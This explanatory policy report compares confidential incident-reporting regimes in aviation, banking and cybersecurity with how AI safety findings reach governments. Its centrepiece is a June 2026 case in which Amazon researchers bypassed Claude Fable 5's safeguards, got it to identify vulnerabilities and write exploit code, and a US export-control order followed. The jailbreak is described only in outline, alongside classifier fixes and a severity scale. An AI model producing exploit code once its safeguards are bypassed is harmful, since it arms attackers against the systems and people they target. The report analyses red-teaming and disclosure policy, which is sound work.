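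The reports cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to send them, and those with a licence to protect have more reason to do so. Once NASA has returned the identification strip, nobody can ask the reporter further questions. The FAA may also fail to act on what it learns. Pilots had told NASA for years about close calls with helicopters near Reagan National Airport in Washington before an Army helicopter and an airliner collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. In data the FAA had before the crash, the National Transportation Safety Board found more than 15,000 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner came close to each other near the airport.

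Removing names protects pilots better than it would protect people in the small AI industry, because any one of thousands of pilots might have written a given report about a confusing runway.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act lets companies share technical data about cyberattacks with the government and with each other. Most of the data are "cyber threat indicators", such as the address of a server that distributes malicious software or a way to get past a security control. Companies can also share defensive measures, such as a rule that blocks the server. Sharing is voluntary, and under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, nothing in the Act allows a federal agency to demand the data or to make a grant or contract depend on receiving them.

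If customers sue a company over what it shared, the U.S. Code's *Protection from liability* (2024) requires courts to dismiss the lawsuit promptly, provided the company followed the Act. For example, the company must remove personal information unrelated to the threat. To share with the federal government, it must generally use a system run by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), although it can also discuss a threat with its own regulator. The Act creates no duty to share, and no duty to warn anyone after receiving an indicator.

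Competitors and journalists cannot get shared cyber threat indicators through a public-records request, because the U.S. Code requires officials to withhold them from the public. A company that shares indicators also keeps any trade-secret protection or legal privilege it already had.

Regulators may not use a shared indicator to regulate a company's "lawful activities", including through enforcement actions, but they may use indicators to inform new cybersecurity rules. Other officials may use them to defend computer systems, to respond to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to protect children. Prosecutors may use them against listed crimes, including fraud, identity theft, espionage and the theft of trade secrets.

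The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS whose initials happen to match the Act's, runs a free service called Automated Indicator Sharing. It passes indicators between computers in real time and conceals who supplied them. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these yearly totals:

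| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

Participation fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, from 52 federal agencies to 18 and from 252 companies and other outside participants to 87. The inspector general blamed CISA for doing too little to recruit new participants. The inspector general also asked 135 participants for their views, and ten replied, all of them private. They said the service was useful, but this is weak evidence that those who remained like it.

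The volume of data depended on a few large contributors. It fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing over what The Record describes as unspecified security concerns. It recovered in 2024 after a private cybersecurity platform joined in March and supplied 89% of the indicators in the collection open to all participants. The total could collapse again if that company left. The number of indicators is also a poor measure of their value, since one report of a new attack method may matter more than a million server addresses that attackers have already abandoned.

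For the Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), inspectors general from seven departments and agencies examined how officials used the data. Senior computer-crime prosecutors could not recall any case in which shared information had served as evidence. The Justice Department does not count such cases, and officials said they could not credit a prosecution to shared information alone because the material usually comes from several sources. The data may therefore have produced an unknown number of leads.

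According to the same report, a security centre at the Treasury received some information weeks or months after the attackers had been active. The Commerce Department found that many indicators came with too little context to show whether they were still relevant. The Justice Department reported that some companies still expect trouble with regulators if they cooperate with law enforcement, even though the Act limits how regulators can use shared information.

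Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 for ten years, and it expired at the end of September 2025 during a government shutdown. Perkins Coie's *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025) explains that a spending law of 12 November revived it until 30 January 2026. It lapsed again for a few days until a law signed on 3 February extended it to 30 September and made the renewal retroactive, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). Even without the retroactive renewal, a clause in the Act protected data that companies had shared before a lapse.

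In September 2026 Congress passed another short extension of the cyber information-sharing Act, to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) identifies Senator Rand Paul, who wants changes to address free speech, as the main obstacle to a longer one. Industry groups told Congress that Gold Eagle, the Treasury's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on the Act's protections. The House has passed a defence bill that would renew the Act through 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Banks and utilities are among those pressing for the House's text, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

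### Can wrongdoers hide behind their own reports?

The main objection to confidential reporting is that wrongdoers can report first and then claim protection. All three systems reduce this risk by protecting the report while still allowing punishment for most of the underlying conduct.

A bank that files a suspicious activity report is usually reporting a customer rather than itself. The law protects it from lawsuits over the report but gives it no immunity for laundering money or failing to report. TD Bank filed these reports, as all large banks do, but still pleaded guilty in 2024 to charges that included conspiracy to launder money, and agreed to pay about $3 billion.

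The secrecy does give banks some protection from private lawsuits. Victims of a fraud sometimes sue the bank that held the fraudster's account. The best proof that the bank suspected him would be a report it filed while continuing to serve him, but the victims cannot get it. They can get the account records, but it is harder to show from those what the bank must have noticed.

In aviation, a pilot who breaks a rule on purpose gets no waiver, but the FAA must prove that the violation was deliberate without using the pilot's report. A careless pilot can also file a report after every mistake and escape punishment the first time the FAA catches one, though the five-year condition means that this will not work again soon afterward. In return, the FAA gets reports about hazards that it might otherwise never hear of. This seems a good trade as long as nobody was hurt, and the exception for accidents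 removes most of the cases in which somebody was.

The ban on using information "derived" from a report could protect wrongdoers more than the ban on using the report itself. If FAA investigators read reports with names on them, a pilot could claim that the whole case came from one, and the FAA would have to prove that it had found its evidence independently. NASA largely prevents this dispute by removing the names before the FAA sees the reports. Banking law instead lets investigators use a report to find further evidence. An AI law that limited the use of findings would have to choose between these approaches. If it banned the use of derived information without an intermediary like NASA, a company could report a problem to its regulator and then contest any later case about it by claiming that the evidence came from its report.

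The cybersecurity law's limit on regulators covers only lawful activities, so a company that broke the law cannot rely on it. The regulator would still have to show that it used the indicator for a purpose the Act permits, and enforcing an unrelated rule probably would not qualify. But the regulator can get its evidence elsewhere, because the Act leaves in place every other legal duty to give the government information, as well as protections for whistleblowers. The Act also allows disclosure in a criminal prosecution when another law requires it.

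Most cyber threat indicators would be poor evidence against the company that shared them. The address of an attacker's server, for example, does not show whether the company ignored warnings to fix its software. But an AI company's report that its model can help someone build a weapon may itself prove that the company should have added safeguards or delayed a release. A ban on regulatory use would therefore hinder an AI enforcer more than it hinders a cybersecurity regulator.

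### What keeps reports coming

It is hard to tell how much these protections increase reporting. Banks must file reports or risk fines. The millions they file show that a legal duty backed by penalties produces reports, but not what banks would send voluntarily in return for secrecy and protection from lawsuits.

Aviation offers better evidence, because most people who report to NASA have no duty to do so. Pilots distrusted the FAA's programme even though it offered immunity, while NASA's version has lasted half a century. This suggests that who receives a report matters as well as what the recipient promises. But NASA took over after only about a year, so nobody knows whether pilots would eventually have trusted the FAA.

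The cybersecurity figures give the most reason to doubt that legal protection is enough. Participation rose until 2020 and then fell under the same protections, so they cannot explain either change. Recruitment and the usefulness of the data probably mattered more. The protections lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025, which appears to have had a limited effect on sharing, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. This is weak evidence because the lapse was so short. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the protections, and a longer lapse might have given their lawyers time to stop the sharing.

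The reporters' incentives also differ. A pilot who made a mistake that a controller saw can protect their licence by reporting it to NASA. A company that shares an indicator gets protection from a lawsuit it could have avoided by not sharing, and other companies get most of the benefit. Immunity probably works best when reporting reduces a risk the reporter already faces.

An outside AI evaluator has less to gain from immunity, because it usually has no violation of its own to report. Protection from lawsuits would help if a developer threatened to sue over a breach of confidentiality. But an evaluator protected by rules like these could still lose its access to the model, whereas a bank can keep watching a customer's account after reporting the customer.

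## The June 2026 export-control order against Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, no rules like those for banks' and pilots' reports covered findings about AI. That month, Amazon told the White House about a weakness in Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic had just released. By the end of the next day, the US Commerce Department had issued an order that led Anthropic to shut the model down worldwide. It was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

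Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model on Tuesday 9 June. Claude Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets them look for flaws in their own software. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 is better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws, which made Fable 5's safeguards very important. Within about two days, Amazon researchers had bypassed those safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit one.

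### From release to shutdown

The government published neither the order nor its reasons, as the law and policy site Just Security pointed out. The public record consists of leaked letters, Anthropic's statements, and anonymous accounts that people on both sides gave to reporters. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gave a detailed account the day after the order. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, added interviews with more than half a dozen people involved. Anthropic gave its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, from the night of the shutdown, and in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), from 30 June. Times are US Eastern.

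| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, publicly |
| By 11 June | Amazon tells Anthropic about the bypass | Herrera and Nolan, no source given |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells White House officials, then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent | Two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, in Herrera and Nolan |
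| 11 June, evening, to 12 June, morning | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed people, in Axios |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 | An unnamed official, in Axios |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source, in Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's letter arrives | Anthropic, publicly; reporters later obtained the letter |
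| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | Axios |
| 26 June | Commerce lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 | A letter that reporters saw |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the controls on both models | Both sides, publicly |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access to Fable 5 | Anthropic, publicly |

The two sides disagree most about Friday 12 June. The official describes hours of talks that morning, while a person familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable 5 a national security threat. Both accounts could be true if the morning's talks covered the bypass but not export controls. The 90 minutes ran out at about 2:30 p.m., nearly three hours before the letter came. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was still arguing with officials after they had told him that controls were coming.

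David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, wrote on X that Anthropic refused to act. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) summarises his account, in which officials asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, he said no, and they reluctantly imposed the controls. Anthropic's two published accounts don't mention the request. The model stayed online until the order came, so the company clearly did not do what officials wanted in the time they gave it. But its source says the 1 p.m. caller gave no details of the threat, and a company would want some before withdrawing its main new product.

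The officials who heard from Amazon had also been thinking about export controls for weeks. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it first threatened Anthropic with them after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post account that the government approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic says it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

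The administration and Anthropic were also in court over a separate dispute. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" because it would not permit every lawful military use of its models. Sacks denied that the dispute had anything to do with the order, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

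### What an export-control letter can order

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which American technology needs an export licence, normally through published rules. It can also send an individual company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. The bureau had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

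In a letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on a copy of the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison for a wilful violation, so few executives would keep a model running while their lawyers contested the order.

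The letter applied to people inside the United States through the rule on "deemed exports". If a French engineer on a work visa in California reads a controlled chip design, the law treats this as an export to France. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign nationals. It therefore shut off both models for everyone, including the Americans the order did not cover.

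It is doubtful that using an AI model counts as an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of a technology, meaning that a foreign person sees the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a Fable 5 user sees only answers to prompts, not the model's code or its weights, the numbers that make up the model. The bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules and has said that potential access alone to a technology is not a release.

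The government could reply that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to recovering source code from object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Engineers can do this with a lot of effort, yet the deemed-export rule explicitly excludes object code.

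Another theory is that the answers themselves are the export. Export law covers "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so an answer that helped someone build one might need a licence. Rozenshtein (2026) considers this arguable in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, and thinks the order's legal basis was at least plausible on its face. But the letter named the two models rather than any kind of answer. He writes that to justify blocking every answer to every foreigner, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers. The case would then depend on Amazon's finding.

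Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". One reason is that it cited a rule about military intelligence in a fixed set of countries, including China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners from every country. The House of Representatives had also passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing controls did not cover it.

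Anthropic had few ways to contest the order. A company can apply for the licence and appeal some decisions to the under secretary who runs the same bureau. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 Act from the law that companies normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. A company can still sue by claiming that the bureau exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The firm Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that access to a model is not an export, but the government withdrew the controls a week later.

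The bureau also did not need other departments to agree. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary, told a House committee in July that "is informed" letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, according to S&P Global (2026). The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, longer than a court's emergency order normally lasts without a hearing, and no independent decision-maker ever examined the grounds for them.

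Members of Congress also had to work from press reports. In a letter of 18 June, House members asked Commerce about the order and relied on "publicly available accounts" and talks with experts to describe its legal basis (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

### The evidence behind the order

Nobody disputes that Amazon's bypass worked. The disagreement is over how much it mattered.

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and called the vulnerabilities in it few, minor and already known. Anthropic left out of the statement that the model had also written exploit code, but included this in its post of 30 June, along with the results of repeating the work on other models. Three of them, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same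 vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

Anthropic ran these tests in its own defense and has not published the transcripts. However, most of the models are on sale to anyone, so if the results were wrong, Amazon or the government could easily have shown it, and neither has done so publicly.

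Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's request. She sits on a committee that advises the Commerce Department on technology, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says that the model did the kind of work that defenders of computer systems need from it every day, and that the report should never have led to an export control. Because Anthropic chose her, she is closer to an expert witness for the defence than to a neutral referee. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter that also called the threat overstated. By Moussouris's account, the colleagues who joined her had not read the report, so their signatures add little to the technical evidence.

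She also writes that the researchers tested the models on flaws that were already public or that they had planted themselves. This weakens the case on both sides. A model can recognise a public flaw from its training data, so spotting one is poor evidence that Fable 5 would help an attacker find new ones. Anthropic's finding that weaker models could do equally well also does not show what Fable 5 would have done with harder material. A better test would be to try the bypass on flaws that only Mythos 5 could find. If Fable 5 found them, the safeguards had failed where it mattered. Nobody has published such a test, although Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos.

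Officials had a reason to worry even if the demonstrated result was minor. They told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because none exceeded Mythos's level. On this view, bypassing Fable 5's safeguards is more serious than doing the same to a weaker model, because the next attempt might unlock much more capability. Sacks went further and said that the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Neither Anthropic nor Moussouris describes anything in the report that matches his claim.

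Anthropic answers that a narrow bypass unlocks only one behaviour. It says that before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a "universal" bypass that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. This is fairly good evidence that such a bypass was hard to find, but it doesn't show that none existed, and Anthropic itself expected somebody to find one eventually.

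The two sides had no common measure of how bad a bypass was. In July, Anthropic published a draft scale that scores a bypass from 0 to 4 on each of these questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- How many different tasks does it work on?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack?
- How easily could an attacker discover it?

The scores are added up and converted to a severity level, but a bypass that scores zero on the first question is automatically given the lowest level. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would probably have been put at that level. Officials might reject the scale because it starts from what a bypass has already unlocked, and they were worried about what it might unlock next. However, the scorer can raise the calculated level, but not lower it.

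Amazon's finding may also have been only part of the reason for the order. Albergotti (2026) reports in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* that, according to one person familiar with the matter, officials suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Nolan adds that officials reportedly suspected the group of using the same bypass as Amazon, but that the evidence for this was unclear. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks with the company.

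The scope of the order fits this second concern better than the first. A weakness in Fable 5's safeguards is no reason to restrict Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations. A fear that foreigners who should not have had access were using Mythos 5 would explain why the order covered it and why the letter cited a rule about military intelligence. If that fear was the main reason for the order, Anthropic used its calls with officials to rebut evidence for the lesser concern.

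It is also unclear whether the government's own evaluators influenced the order. When a congresswoman asked Kessler about Jassy's warning, he said, "It wasn't based on a phone call," and that the bureau had evaluated the risks. He pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, when asked whether the bureau had done its own analysis. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports instead that the White House asked the NSA to check Amazon's finding, and that the NSA confirmed that the safeguards could be removed. Neither CAISI nor the NSA has published an assessment from before the order.

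The only published account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which says the centre tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic does not say when CAISI tested the originals. If it did so before 12 June, the government already held a finding that favoured the company it was about to act against. A criminal prosecutor would have had to disclose such a finding to the defence, but export law imposes no such duty on the Commerce Department.

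### Amazon as the source

Axios named Amazon as the source on Saturday 13 June, less than a day after the order. Sacks did not name the company, but described the source as a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government, which left few candidates. Anthropic confirmed Amazon's role in its post of 30 June. In July, Kessler still declined to confirm or deny that Jassy had spoken to the White House.

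Officials could not have kept Amazon's identity from Anthropic by staying silent, because Amazon had reported the bypass to Anthropic first. Security researchers usually tell the company first so that it can fix the problem, and Amazon was probably right to do so. But an anonymous tip to the government does not protect a source that has already told the company what it found.

Sources give three accounts of how the finding reached officials. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that Jassy happened to mention it on a call about something else, and that officials then sent him to Bessent. Axios's sources say that Amazon called to share a report. Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the new model. Amazon says only that governments often seek its advice on security and that it does not discuss the details. The difference would matter in a criminal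 case, because prosecutors might have to search Amazon's files if the government had asked for the test.

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, supplied it with computing power, and sold access to its models through Amazon's cloud service. It was also one of the first organisations to get Mythos through Glasswing. A shutdown threatened all of this, so Amazon seems to have reported against its own financial interest, which is a reason to believe it took the finding seriously. But Amazon also develops AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and it sells cloud services to the government. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's most advanced models, so he may not have wanted action against Anthropic in particular. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether he expected export controls.

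Other people could repeat the test, so none of this makes the finding wrong. An enforcer should still record what its source stands to gain or lose, as police do with informers. It is not publicly known whether the Commerce Department did this.

The five other companies' calls to officials are harder to assess because The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* mentions other technology executives but not what they had found. The companies may have tested Fable 5 themselves, or they may have heard about Amazon's report and passed on their concern, in which case officials heard about the same finding from six companies. Anthropic believed the government had received only one bypass.

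Amazon seems to have kept its access to Anthropic's models. The two companies reviewed the report together and are now working with Microsoft, Google and others on the severity scale. The worst reported consequence for Amazon is that its employees joked about having "snitched". But Anthropic needs Amazon's money and computers, and could not easily punish it. A nonprofit evaluator that gets a few days with each new model has no such leverage. Amazon's experience is therefore weak evidence of what would happen to a small evaluator that did the same.

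### Did the order need to be so fast and so secret?

Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, by an export lawyer, reasonably argues that if officials believed foreigners could use the bypass to get dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and settle the technical questions later. Unlike a cyberattack, a suspension can be reversed. An official who had Amazon's report on Friday afternoon could not have known that eight other models would produce the same exploit code.

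But Anthropic told officials that same day that other models could do it, and someone with access to those models could have checked the claim over the weekend. The controls nevertheless stayed fully in place for two weeks. Even if officials were right to act quickly at first, they should have reviewed the decision sooner.

Leaving the reasons out of the letter is harder to defend. Anthropic already had what it believed to be the report, knew who had written it, and needed to understand the bypass to block it. The omission hid neither Amazon's involvement nor the technique from the company. It did prevent anyone else from judging the decision, and it left Anthropic to guess which report it was answering.

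If the government had secret intelligence about a Chinese group, it could have given Anthropic a summary instead of sharing nothing. One sentence saying that officials suspected a foreign group of using this bypass would have been enough for the company to start looking. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks on the safeguards, so it might have been able to tell whether anyone besides Amazon had used the technique.

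The order also restricted some of the people who might have fixed the problem. Rozenshtein warned on 15 June that the controls could block Anthropic's foreign researchers, whose help the company might need, from accessing the models. On 26 June, Commerce let those employees use Mythos 5 again.

A mistaken order would harm many people. Anthropic says that Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people, and a British member of parliament said that hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. The organisations in Glasswing lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers could still use other models. On the published evidence, the order probably prevented little harm from the bypass that Amazon reported. Good evidence of Chinese access to Mythos could change this judgement, but officials have not shown any.

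### The withdrawal and its conditions

The government lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that under the letter, Fable 5 remained restricted and Lutnick could change the list at any time. Lutnick credited Anthropic with "significant progress", but it was not clear how the company had addressed the government's concerns.

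On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. According to the letter, which Reuters saw and The Indian Express (2026) quotes, Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report any malicious activity. CNA quotes Lutnick as saying publicly that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Days before the June order, the president had signed an executive order that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

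Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Moussouris had predicted that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would make the model worse for defenders. If Anthropic's figure is right, she was wrong that the behaviour couldn't be fixed, though the extra blocked requests suggest she was partly right about the effect on defenders. Press accounts from mid-June reported that officials were demanding safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many experts consider impossible, but the officials settled for much less.

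The Commerce Department can bring back the controls if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by two lawyers who advise government contractors, points out that the letter defines neither condition and does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The condition most important to the supply of future findings is Anthropic's promise to share information. The company has said it will quickly tell the government about significant bypasses and misuse, give officials earlier access to new models, and join a planned federal clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. It has also opened a programme for outside researchers to report bypasses of Fable 5. Officials should therefore hear about more problems than before.

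But no published term limits what Commerce may do with Anthropic's reports of weaknesses in its models, whereas FAA rules protect pilots who report to NASA. Commerce shut down two of Anthropic's models over such evidence and can do so again without a hearing. Anthropic can't safely hide a serious bypass, because that might break its commitments, but it could look less hard for bypasses or describe the ones it finds as minor.

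Other developers face similar incentives without having signed anything. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process for showing models to the government before release. One person told Axios that companies would no longer defy the White House, and OpenAI soon limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. This probably gives officials earlier access to new models. But Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned Nolan's readers that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Both could happen if companies hand over their models on time but write down less about what their own tests find.

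## Government evaluators in Britain and the United States

Britain's AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, both began in November 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute, and both depend on AI companies agreeing to take part. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, pointed out in its September 2026 statement *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* that AISI has no statutory power and that developers deal with it voluntarily. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and is not a regulator.

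### How the institutes get access

CAISI signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more in May 2026, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements let CAISI test models before and after release. By May 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often give CAISI versions with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other parts of the government can take part in the evaluations, and CAISI can run tests in classified settings.

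AISI has similar access. In July 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were giving AISI their recent core models before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have also given it private tools and details of their safeguards, as AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes. Testers who know how a filter works can target its weak points, which matters when they have only a few days.

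AISI can lose this access through no fault of its own. In September 2026 the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their newest models until US officials had tested them, according to a Politico report cited in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A US official said the aim was to secure American systems first. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model and said that only US organisations had it.

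By 12 October AISI had regained access to new models. Narayan announced that it was testing "the latest generation", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not name the others. He concedes in The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### Confidentiality and onward sharing

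According to NIST's announcement, the agreements support information-sharing. Neither the announcement nor AISI's account of its work with Anthropic and OpenAI specifies what the evaluator must keep secret or whom it may tell. Except for a company's lawyers, who can read the agreement it signed, anyone trying to determine these terms has to start from the general law.

In the United States, the Freedom of Information Act lets agencies refuse requests for trade secrets and confidential business information. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose such information without legal authority. Britain's Freedom of Information Act exempts information that a public body received in confidence if releasing it would let the supplier sue. It also has exemptions for commercial interests and national security.

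These laws mostly protect a developer from competitors and journalists. They protect it much less when one part of the government passes information to another, which is the greater worry for a developer that fears a fine or a ban.

British law also lets people break a confidence to prevent serious danger. In *W v Egdell* (1990), lawyers for a man detained after killing five people hired a psychiatrist to examine him, hoping to get him moved to a less secure hospital. The psychiatrist concluded that the man was still dangerous. When the lawyers dropped the application, the psychiatrist sent his report to the hospital anyway, and the Court of Appeal held that he was entitled to do so. If AISI found that a model posed an immediate danger, it could make a similar argument for telling the police. But *Egdell* permits disclosure without requiring it, and the developer could still withhold its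 next model from AISI.

Parliament has removed most of the legal doubt about giving information to the intelligence agencies. Under section 19 of the Counter-Terrorism Act 2008, anyone may give them information that helps them do their work without breaching a duty of confidence. The agencies may then disclose it for criminal proceedings. The National Cyber Security Centre, which works closely with AISI, is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, so AISI could lawfully give a finding to the Centre, which could pass it to a prosecutor. The prosecutor would then face the problems with secret evidence that already arise in British terrorism cases.

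### Where a finding goes

Evaluators usually report their findings to the developer first, and repairs can be quick. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take over the systems the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It also said AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

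Findings also go to officials. The UK government's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a factsheet on AISI's first report on trends in AI, says AISI's results inform policy and feed into daily contact with companies, national security partners and foreign counterparts. In the United States, CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security whose founding members came from bodies such as the Defense Department, the Energy Department and the National Institutes of Health.

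The two institutes also share findings with each other. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and to share research and model access. They published joint reports on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that year, and another in July 2026 on the cyber abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Kimi K3's developer could not punish the institutes by withdrawing access, because anyone can download the model.

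The public gets reports such as the one on Zero Energy, usually without the details that would help an attacker. Parliament gets these too, but MPs have had trouble getting more. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI's director, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its request for a meeting. AISI then offered a date when MPs would be away.

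Of these recipients, only ministers can punish a developer or block a release, using powers that Parliament or Congress gave them for other purposes. The shortest route to such a power is inside the US Commerce Department, where CAISI answers to the same secretary as the Bureau of Industry and Security, which used the Export Control Reform Act against Fable 5. NIST's announcement of the agreements contains no promise that CAISI will keep its findings from the bureau. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices, so it could also use a finding that contradicted a company's public safety claims.

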